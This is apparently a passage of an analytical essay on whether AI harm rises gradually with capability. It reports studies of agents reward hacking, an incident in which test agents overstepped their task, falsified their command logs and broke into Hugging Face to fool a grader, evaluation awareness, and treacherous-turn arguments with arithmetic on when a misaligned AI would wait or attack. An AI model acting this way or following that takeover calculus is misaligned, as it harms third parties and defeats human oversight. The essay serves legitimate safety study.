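Pan and colleagues' graphs show the drops as steep falls. Each environment has its own scoring, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared directly. The networks also span a wide range of sizes, and some drops might look more gradual if more sizes in between had been tested. In four of the nine cases, the larger networks did no worse on the true objective despite faulty rewards, and in one version of Riverraid a faulty reward made them play better.

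The researchers also tried to detect the misbehaving AIs automatically by comparing each one's actions with those of a small AI they trusted. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks, and each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. Good behaviour in smaller models did not guarantee good behaviour in larger ones, and automatic checks could miss the change to misbehaviour even after it had happened.

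Those AIs were tiny by today's standards, and misbehaviour in current models does not follow a single trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on two models from November 2026, the best at hacking that OpenAI had released. They behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An average over all kinds of misbehaviour would have hidden that increase.

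### Cheating without any new ability

Misbehaviour can also jump when ability hasn't changed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program to be checked by several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

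Only 7 percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model, without retraining it, in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. Almost the whole effect came from the first one.

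| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's starting rate is much higher here than when it worked alone, possibly because the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid tested that sentence separately, 30 of 68 agents cheated when it was included and 4 of 68 when it was left out, although neither group had seen anyone cheat.

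The shared file probably did add some new ability by teaching agents how to cheat. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But the sentence about acceptance had a larger effect, and it taught no method. Even when the code was identical, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, though that can't be the whole explanation, since two-thirds still copied the cheat after the reversal.

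The new behaviour lasted for a while. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on a different problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file. The rate fell to 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

Vaid's set-up gave models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because no honest program could pass every test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat himself. Models also differed greatly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly, but it doesn't have to, and whether it does may depend on how a company trains its models.

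Across a large group, the change was slower. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents gave warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An observer could have caught the spread early by watching a whole network, but would not have expected it from the results on the second problem alone.

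### Which jumps depend on the measure?

Many jumps in ability can look gradual under a different measure, such as counting correct digits instead of correct sums, or steps of an attack instead of completed attacks. Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws is harder to explain this way, because it appears in an index of many tests. METR's time horizons appear to have grown smoothly, but their margins of error are wide enough to hide a jump about as large as Mythos Preview's lead.

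No such change in measurement would smooth out Vaid's main result, because GPT-5.6 Luna had the same capability, in any unit, when 7 percent of agents cheated as when 94 percent did. The traffic networks did differ in size, so a finer scale might spread out the change, but a parked car would still not count as half merged.

Harm depends on both ability and behaviour. A rise from 7 to 94 percent means 13 times as many cheating agents, and how much damage each can do depends on how capable AIs are by then. The later such a change comes, the worse it could be, even if ability has grown steadily. A developer who tests agents one at a time could measure their abilities accurately and still fail to anticipate the change, which is why Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work.

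## Has real harm from AI kept pace with its capability?

The harm that AI does in the world depends on more than what models can do and how they tend to behave. It also depends on how many people use them, which computers they can reach, and how good the safeguards and defenders are. Roughly,

harm = number of uses × chance that a use goes badly × average damage when it does

A graph of harm over time can't show by itself how harm depends on capability, because other factors also affect harm. If the number of uses doubles while developers halve the failure rate, total harm stays the same even if the models have become far more capable. If a company connects an AI to its payment system, the possible damage increases immediately, although the model hasn't changed.

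### Counting incidents

Reported AI incidents seem to have grown more slowly than capability, although the two have no common unit. The most widely cited count comes from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The security consultancy RockCyber, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. At the pace METR measured up to 2025, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete more than triples in a year. Incidents probably also grew more slowly than use, since OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October.

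The count also depends on what editors have time to enter. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026. Atherton's figure for May to July 2026 is 148, but that batch includes older cases and a cluster of reports from Kosovo. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the totals for past years keep changing.

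The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that had collected about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards from the news by mid-September 2026. That is about eleven times the number in the AI Incident Database, largely because the monitor includes events that might lead to harm. One entry, for example, is a warning about AI from China's minister of state security. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise in reported incidents may reflect increased coverage of AI.

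Most of these incidents have little to do with the most capable models. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes 51 percent of the database's incidents as intentional. Of the 426 that involve malicious use, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the AI systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos. Only 2 percent of incidents happened before a company released its system, and the database includes very few accidents inside laboratories, which may reveal the most about the next generation of models.

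### Software flaws

Computer security has better records. Organisations around the world number each newly found software flaw, and the security firm VulnCheck lists the flaws that attackers have exploited. By mid-November 2026, organisations had numbered over 100,000 flaws that year, more than twice the figure for the whole of 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). In June, forecasters quoted in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) had expected about 66,000 for the year.

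Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of these flaws. That share has been steady during 2026, so the number exploited is growing quickly along with the total. Clubic gives VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws as 1,363, which is close to 1.4 percent of 100,000. For 2025, VulnCheck (2026) counted 884, out of about 48,000 flaws reported by Cisco Talos.

The increase was also uneven. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, which leaves 868 for the next four and a half months. The monthly rates below are based on these figures.

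| Period | Flaws recorded per month | Exploited flaws per month | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 5,900 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | about 14,000 | about 190 | 1.3% |

In the first half of 2026, attackers barely sped up while the number of recorded flaws rose sharply. Garrity concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest", but warned that attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public. Since July, both rates have more than doubled. VulnCheck may have become better at spotting attacks or added older ones to its list, so the later figure is less certain.

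Even so, exploitation has probably grown more slowly than AI's ability to hack. The monthly number of exploited flaws grew about 2.6-fold in the roughly 14 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. If hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, it grew about eightfold in that time.

One reason is that defenders use the same tools. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in a July update to its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). A record number of reported flaws can therefore indicate safer software. Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. But attackers have become quicker, with the median time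 between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

None of these figures measures damage. The NotPetya malware, which spread partly through a single Windows flaw, would have added one to the 2017 count, but the US government estimated that it did about $10 billion of damage.

### Cars, chatbots and viruses

Greater capability can also reduce harm. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. A car that sees better and reacts faster hits fewer things, and its makers want it to avoid crashes.

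Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about rarer events. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's record covers. And because the cars share software, many of them could make the same mistake at once, even if their average record is good. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. The company said nobody crashed.

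Chatbots can do severe harm to individuals without being especially capable. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the allegations are true, the harm came from vulnerable people having access to a persuasive companion at all hours, which takes no skill at hacking or science. The number of users matters more. A chatbot with a billion users that seriously harmed one in a million of them would harm a thousand people. Better models might recognise distress sooner, but people might also trust them more and be more likely to follow bad advice.

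In biology, people fear that AI will help an unskilled person make a weapon. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule this out through testing. But answering questions about virology is easier than growing a virus, so the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. It asked 153 novices to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 who could use AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

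The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Chance could explain these differences, but AI might also have helped at each step by too little to show up in the number of people who finished. The trial is evidence that good answers did not quickly turn novices into virologists. But it used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable, so it is weak evidence about what would happen now.

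### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents doing serious unauthorised damage on their own initiative. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is the fullest account of what followed. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and warn that it made errors they may have missed.

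The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw involved doesn't give access to the flag. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks noticed that it could create folders on an internal server from which all the agents downloaded software, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

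Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would examine their transcripts for signs of cheating, so hundreds of them tried to fool it. Some tried to swap the programs they were attacking for easier ones. Others learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of this technique. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances.

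The agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosts records of similar tests, which might show how the grading worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to release private files. Hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in, and about 700 took part in all. By that afternoon one of them could run its own code on the company's servers.

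Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had also concluded, from its own logs, that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

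Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent did veto another's plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered doing so.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. On 16 July the company was still checking whether the attack had reached customers' data. Safety filters on commercial AI models had blocked its staff's requests to analyse the attack, so the staff used an openly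 available Chinese model instead.

### Was it an intermediate harm?

If harm grows gradually with capability, there should be events like this one with milder ones before it, and there were. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June one agent gained administrator access to the software server, and on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked it offline. OpenAI wiped the server and restarted its tests three days later. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

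The attack also relied more on persistence than on one brilliant step. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they opened a way in. An AI that can retry failed steps would be expected to get through a long plan this way.

The damage is a poor measure of how serious the event was, because it was limited largely by the agents' goal, which was to find clues about a test. One agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but it left the servers alone because it identified huge ethical risks. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more harm. Ranked by money lost, the break-in might well come below the deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million in 2024.

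In other respects the event makes AI look more dangerous than it usually is. OpenAI had switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the actions, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Few organisations could run so many agents for days. The agents also made little effort to hide from people, and Hugging Face expelled them within days, so their success does not show that they could have kept their access against a determined defence.

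The break-in is therefore good evidence that what AIs can and will do changes gradually, but much weaker evidence that harm will grow in proportion.

### Catastrophic harm

The record shows that harm from AI is not proportional to its general capability. Better driving software has meant fewer injuries, and chatbots may have contributed to deaths even though they could not threaten a city. The record also shows that harm does not stay at zero until AI reaches superintelligence, since AIs far short of that level have already done things that alarm people.

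The record so far provides very little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because none has happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been the same in each of the past four years, four years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 53 percent. The true chance was presumably far lower, but mainly because the AIs of those years were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, since no one would be left to examine a record that included it.

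The trend in smaller harms is also an unreliable guide to the harm from an AI takeover attempt. Fraud, crashes and exploited flaws are common enough to count, but they are spread over many separate victims, whereas the outcome of a takeover attempt could depend on whether hundreds of agents can coordinate without their operators noticing. Agents at OpenAI did this for several days while trying to pass a test.

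## Would a partly capable AI with harmful aims wait or act early?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, but an AI with larger aims might be more patient. An AI that wanted to harm people might be able to do some damage now, but choose to do none until it could do far more. Harm could then jump even if ability grew smoothly. The primate comparison leaves this possibility out, because early hominins such as *Homo habilis* stayed on the ground because they couldn't fly to the moon, not because they chose to wait.

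### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines that AI has grown safer for years as it has grown smarter, much as Waymo's cars now crash less often than human drivers. Developers then test a far more capable AI in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't affect the outside world. It cooperates and shows good judgement, so they let it out, and it turns against them.

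The developers wrongly assume that AI will keep getting safer as it gets smarter. A misaligned AI that understands its situation has good reason to cooperate while people can still stop it, and a smarter one will cooperate more convincingly. Once it can win, it no longer has that reason, and it can use its intelligence against people. Bostrom describes the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and calls the switch the treacherous turn.

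Later versions of the argument also cover moderate harm. Suppose an AI could black out a city but could not defeat humanity. It would probably realise that after a blackout people would shut it down, or at least watch it more closely, and that it would then lose its chance to defeat humanity later. So it would do nothing alarming, and might try to pass its aims on to the next model instead. People could then see nothing worse than laboratory curiosities before a catastrophe, even though AI had passed through every intermediate level of ability.

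Waiting only makes sense for an AI whose aims are far enough in the future. The Hugging Face agents had nothing to gain by waiting, because they wanted to pass a test before their budgets ran out.

### Does waiting require a jump in capability?

Three AI safety researchers argued about this in an online exchange that began in December 2020. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not expect a "warning shot" for deception, meaning a model in real use that causes obvious harm by deceiving people. He thought the advanced AIs of any one period would be much alike. Many would be copies of one model, and earlier AIs would help build later ones, so if one was misaligned, the others probably would be too, with similar aims. In that case, they could all wait for the best moment and act together. None would need to risk acting early for fear of being replaced, since its replacement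 would share its aims.

Rohin Shah replied that this assumed AIs as a group would jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. If they improved gradually, he expected some to try deception and get caught, and others to act despite poor odds because a new system was about to replace them. He also saw no reason why misaligned AIs should have the same wrong aims. People still fail to coordinate even though they are built very much alike.

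Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, defended Hubinger by distinguishing the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually. If AIs became good at deception and at judging their chances before they became able to take over, none would try until it was likely to win, so the first attempt would succeed. He compared this to a ship's captain who suspects that his crew might mutiny. Sensible sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready to join, so the captain sees no small mutinies first, even though nothing about the crew has changed suddenly.

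Shah accepted that a failed takeover need not come before a successful one, but he didn't think this helped much in predicting the future. People constantly deceive each other without being able to take over the world, and he expected the same of AIs. When asked for numbers, he gave the following estimates, which assume that capability doesn't jump and that AIs able to do each level of damage are already doing a significant amount of work while the problem remains unsolved.

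| Kind of warning | One of Shah's examples | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly lost trust | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage, huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides its plan from everyone | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | Simultaneous coups that fail | 20% |

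Kokotajlo was right logically, because the mutiny example doesn't depend on a jump. But the three skills would have to develop in a particular order, and he gave no evidence that they will. Shah's forecast of lesser misdeeds has held up better, since the Hugging Face break-in would have been a crime if people had done it.

That incident also gives Hubinger some support. A captain can learn of a plot if a single sailor talks, but none of those agents, nearly all copies of one model, is known to have told a human. Copies of one AI may keep each other's secrets better than sailors do, although these agents did not keep quiet until they could win.

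### When does waiting pay?

An AI that cares only about eventually succeeding should act now if

chance of success now > chance of success later × probability of lasting until then

where "lasting" means that the AI, or a successor with the same aims, is still running and still has its opportunity. Suppose its chance is 5 percent now and would be 80 percent later. Five divided by 80 is 0.0625, so it should wait unless its probability of lasting is below about 6 percent. If its present chance were 40 percent, it should act unless it was more likely than not to last.

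A weak AI therefore has a strong reason to wait even when its chance of survival is poor. It has less reason to wait as it becomes more capable, because there is less left to gain. If its chance of success starts at 10 percent and rises by ten percentage points a year, the best time to act depends on how likely it is to survive each further year.

| Probability of lasting each year | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time |
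|---|---|---|
| 95% | after 9 years | 100% |
| 85% | after 5 years | 60% |
| 70% | after 2 years | 30% |
| 60% | after 1 year | 20% |

Only the AI in the first row behaves like Bostrom's. The AI in the third row has made no mistake, but its attempt still has a 70% chance of failing. So even AIs that judge their chances perfectly may try and fail if they don't expect to last.

Faster progress gives an AI more reason to wait. If the chance of success rose by 30 percentage points a year, the AI in the second row would do best to wait three years, when it would be certain to win. Kokotajlo said he expected successful deceptions along the way in slow takeoffs with many different AIs, but he thought other scenarios more likely. The arithmetic supports his distinction, because an AI has less reason to wait when progress is slow.

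AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a new model's aims have little to do with the old one's, a misaligned AI has months rather than years before it is replaced, and the lower rows of the table apply. If aims carry over, as Hubinger expected, replacement hardly matters and the first row is closer. Nobody knows whether aims carry over. Companies could make it less likely by training each model afresh and keeping older models out of the process, but they increasingly use AI to build new models.

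### Attempts that come too early

The calculation also assumes that an AI knows its own chances. The blogger titotal thinks that many will get them badly wrong, since it is extraordinarily hard to predict how billions of people would respond to an attack, and the AI can't rehearse. Clever people often hold foolish beliefs, and he sees no reason why clever AIs wouldn't too. He therefore expects the most overconfident AI to attack first and alert people to the rest. He calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in a well-known video of an online game who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

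He illustrates this with a simulation of a thousand AIs, all secretly plotting. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of success, and each estimates that time for itself. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so most are reasonably accurate. But the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. In a second version, developers release the AIs over five years, and later ones need less preparation and estimate the time more accurately. The first attack then typically comes from an early model that has underestimated the time it needs by more than seven years.

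These results depend heavily on how many AIs make independent mistakes. If each is as likely to overestimate its chances of success as to underestimate them, the probability that none attacks too early is one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten. A million copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and would then count as one. The number of independent AIs is therefore probably closer to the number of separately trained models than to the number of AIs running. There are more than three such models today, counting successive versions and models from Chinese laboratories.

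titotal also found a case in which the AIs win. He spread their release over 50 years, with the preparation needed falling from 100 years to one. The early AIs were overconfident, but they still thought they needed so long that later and better ones overtook them. When he cut the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. He considers this case unlikely. It needs rapid improvement and fairly small errors at the start, and an AI that was hopelessly far from winning would also have to know it.

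AIs with different aims have a further reason to act early. If one waits, another may take control first and have no use for it. Some might agree to wait together, but each would have to trust the others not to act foolishly, because one that acted too soon could expose them all.

Together, these arguments make failed attempts likely in a world with many separately built AIs and a few years of visible progress. They are much weaker if one company is far ahead, or if AI goes from weak to overwhelming in months. Early attempts are still dangerous, because an AI might act with a 30 percent chance of winning, and even one that fails may kill many people first.

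### Offering a deal

People could try to give a misaligned AI a better option than waiting or acting early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that companies pay schemers, AIs that secretly work against their developers, to reveal themselves and cooperate. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the proposal with Julian Stastny and Olli Järviniemi, summarises it in *Linkpost* (2025). AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but earlier ones with no reasonable chance of winning might have no better option than to accept.

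The same arithmetic shows how large an offer would have to be to buy off an AI. If the AI with a 5 percent chance of success now and an 80 percent chance later has an even chance of lasting until then, waiting is worth 40 percent of complete success, and an offer has to beat that. If its chance of lasting is only 2 percent, waiting is worth less than acting now, and any offer worth more than 5 percent of complete success should be enough. The AIs most tempted to act early can therefore be bought off with smaller offers than the patient ones, which are more dangerous.

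A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* gives another reason some AIs might accept a small offer: an AI with limited wants could be satisfied with a minute share of what humanity will eventually have. But the comment also says that confessing has such serious consequences for an AI that it may be afraid even to consider the offer where people can read its reasoning.

An AI also has to believe that people will keep their side of a deal. If it thinks they do so only half the time, they would have to offer it twice as much. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that people can complete soon, and that the AI can check, over promises about the distant future. Companies would also need a way to check what the AI tells them, since an AI with no harmful aims might invent some to collect the reward. They would need confessions that they could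 verify, such as a description of sabotage that engineers could then find in the code.

### What tests have found

Developers look for hidden aims by giving models tempting chances to misbehave. A patient AI would turn down any chance it recognised as a test, so these results mean less as models get better at telling tests from real use. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. But Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

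A model may recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell. OpenAI's November 2026 report found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology while one outside group found large improvements, and Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognised some tests and held back. That is possible, but the results may also differ because the two groups used different tests.

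*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how Google tests for sabotage. The tests use real coding work from inside the company and give a model an opportunity to tamper with safeguards, which an aligned model would have no reason to do. In October 2026 Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests of this kind. But the model's awareness of tests was much higher than before, and Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds evidence both for and against this awareness affecting the results. He quotes the model rejecting one forbidden shortcut because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The model behaved well, but its reason is worrying because it might decide differently if it expected nobody to write the paper.

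Neither company's result settles whether its model has harmful aims. An aligned model may recognise a test, just as an honest job applicant knows when she is in an interview. A model that sabotages nothing may have no wish to, may have missed the opportunity, or may be waiting. Suppose that before testing a model has a 60 percent chance of being aligned, a 30 percent chance of being misaligned and misbehaving in the test, and a 10 percent chance of being misaligned but recognising every test and behaving well. If it passes, the chance that it is aligned rises to 86 percent. A thousand more tests of the same kind would not change that figure, because both of the remaining kinds of model would pass them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes this argument about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes that an absence of observed failures "does not establish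 reliability across settings".

Other tests catch models misbehaving, which is some evidence that not all of today's AIs would wait to act. UK AISI placed models in simulated research jobs at AI companies and checked whether they would carry on with sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 never did. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, found misbehaviour in 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs with Gemini models and attributed much of it to overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. Gemini 4 Argon, which had not interfered with Google's safety monitoring, repeatedly broke its restrictions in an outside test in late October, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. In that test, Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents for the answers to ten mathematics problems that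 did not exist.

Most of this behaviour looks like models trying too hard to finish a task, and very little looks like a plan to gain power. Such models are more like an AI that rushes in unprepared than like Bostrom's patient AI, and developers can expect to keep catching them. But the cases they catch are a biased sample, because an AI that recognised the tests and chose to wait would be recorded as passing.

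## What can an early failure teach about a more capable AI?

A record without disasters is reassuring only if any danger would already be apparent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that later AI systems will be dangerous, and assumes that safe systems never cause disasters. The table shows how likely she should think that danger is after seeing no disaster so far.

| Chance that a disaster would already have happened, if later systems are dangerous | Chance that later systems are dangerous, given no disaster yet |
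|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The 2 percent comes from imagining 100 possible worlds, 20 of them with dangerous systems ahead. In 18 of those 20, a disaster would already have happened, so the clean record rules them out and leaves two dangerous worlds and 80 safe ones. If a disaster would have happened by now in only two of the 20, then 18 dangerous worlds remain with the 80 safe ones, and she has learned almost nothing from the clean record.

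If years pass with little harm from AI, two people can therefore reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake, because they disagree about how early the danger would appear.

The quiet years also change what kind of danger is left, because they mostly rule out dangers that are easy to see. Suppose she can't decide between 90 percent and 10 percent and gives each equal weight. Her estimate falls to 11 percent, but nine-tenths of the remaining risk now comes from the 10 percent case, where danger gives little warning.

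The same arithmetic applies to failures that do occur. Suppose a model cheats on a test, and that such cheating is 90 percent likely if later systems will be dangerous. If it is also 60 percent likely when they will be safe, seeing it raises her estimate of the danger from 20 percent to only 27 percent. If it is 10 percent likely when they will be safe, her estimate rises to 69 percent. Most real cases, including the reward hacking that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, are hard to place between these two examples because nobody knows how often models would cheat if later systems were going to be safe.

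### Can engineers trace the cause?

A failure can also show engineers what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI failures do this, and in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they contrast NASA's engineers with alchemists.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers found that worn wiring, pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had contributed to it. The crew had to vent the cabin before they could open the hatch, and the venting controls were behind the fire. NASA could change all of this, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's count the new spacecraft worked on 15 of the next 16 missions.

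Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the position of alchemists who watched colleagues go mad from an unknown poison. The alchemists didn't know it was mercury, so they didn't know what to stop using. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can find the fault inside the model, because developers grow AIs through training rather than assemble them from parts they understand.

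Collier objects that alchemists wrote painfully specific accounts of their procedures, and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy in much the same tone as about physics. This objection does more to correct the history than to weaken the argument, since an alchemist could record a procedure carefully and still not know which ingredient was poisonous.

People can often find a cause without understanding how it works. An alchemist could have given up one substance at a time and seen whether his symptoms eased. AI researchers can do this far more thoroughly, because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing. In experiments on cheating agents, Vaid found that a single sentence in the instructions made cheating much more common. When OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in spring 2025, it traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users'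 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they write that a laboratory's response does not involve working out what went wrong.

Still, these explanations are less complete than NASA's. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in identified the impossible tasks, the shared server and the agents' mistaken belief about a grader, but could not explain why hundreds of agents carried on after noticing that they were exceeding their task. NASA knew that pure oxygen would feed a fire in any cabin it built, whereas a developer who knows only what triggered a failure in one model has to guess what would trigger it in the next.

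### The general with one new soldier a day

Yudkowsky and Soares call the time when no AI could defeat humanity "Before", and the time when one could "After". Even a failure that engineers fully understand comes from Before, and its lessons may not hold After. Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrates this with a ruler who believes his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army eventually grows large enough for a coup to succeed, but everything the ruler has learned about the general's loyalty comes from days when one would have failed.

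Bensinger then supposes that the ruler can read the general's mind. The ruler catches the general wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and finds a way to stop him thinking about it. The fix has to keep working once a coup would succeed, but the ruler has had no chance to test it under those conditions. The problem is probably worse with AI, because the general stays the same man while his army grows, but an AI that becomes able to win will probably have changed in other ways too.

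The early evidence is still useful, because bad behaviour Before is a good reason to expect trouble After, just as a general who plots with ten soldiers is a bad choice to command ten thousand. Good behaviour Before is a much weaker reason to expect no trouble After.

Will MacAskill thinks that developers have advantages the ruler lacks. They can test a model in a huge variety of situations, and they don't have to align a superintelligence in a single step. People could align a model somewhat below human level, use it to help align a slightly better one, and repeat the process. He still puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10 percent.

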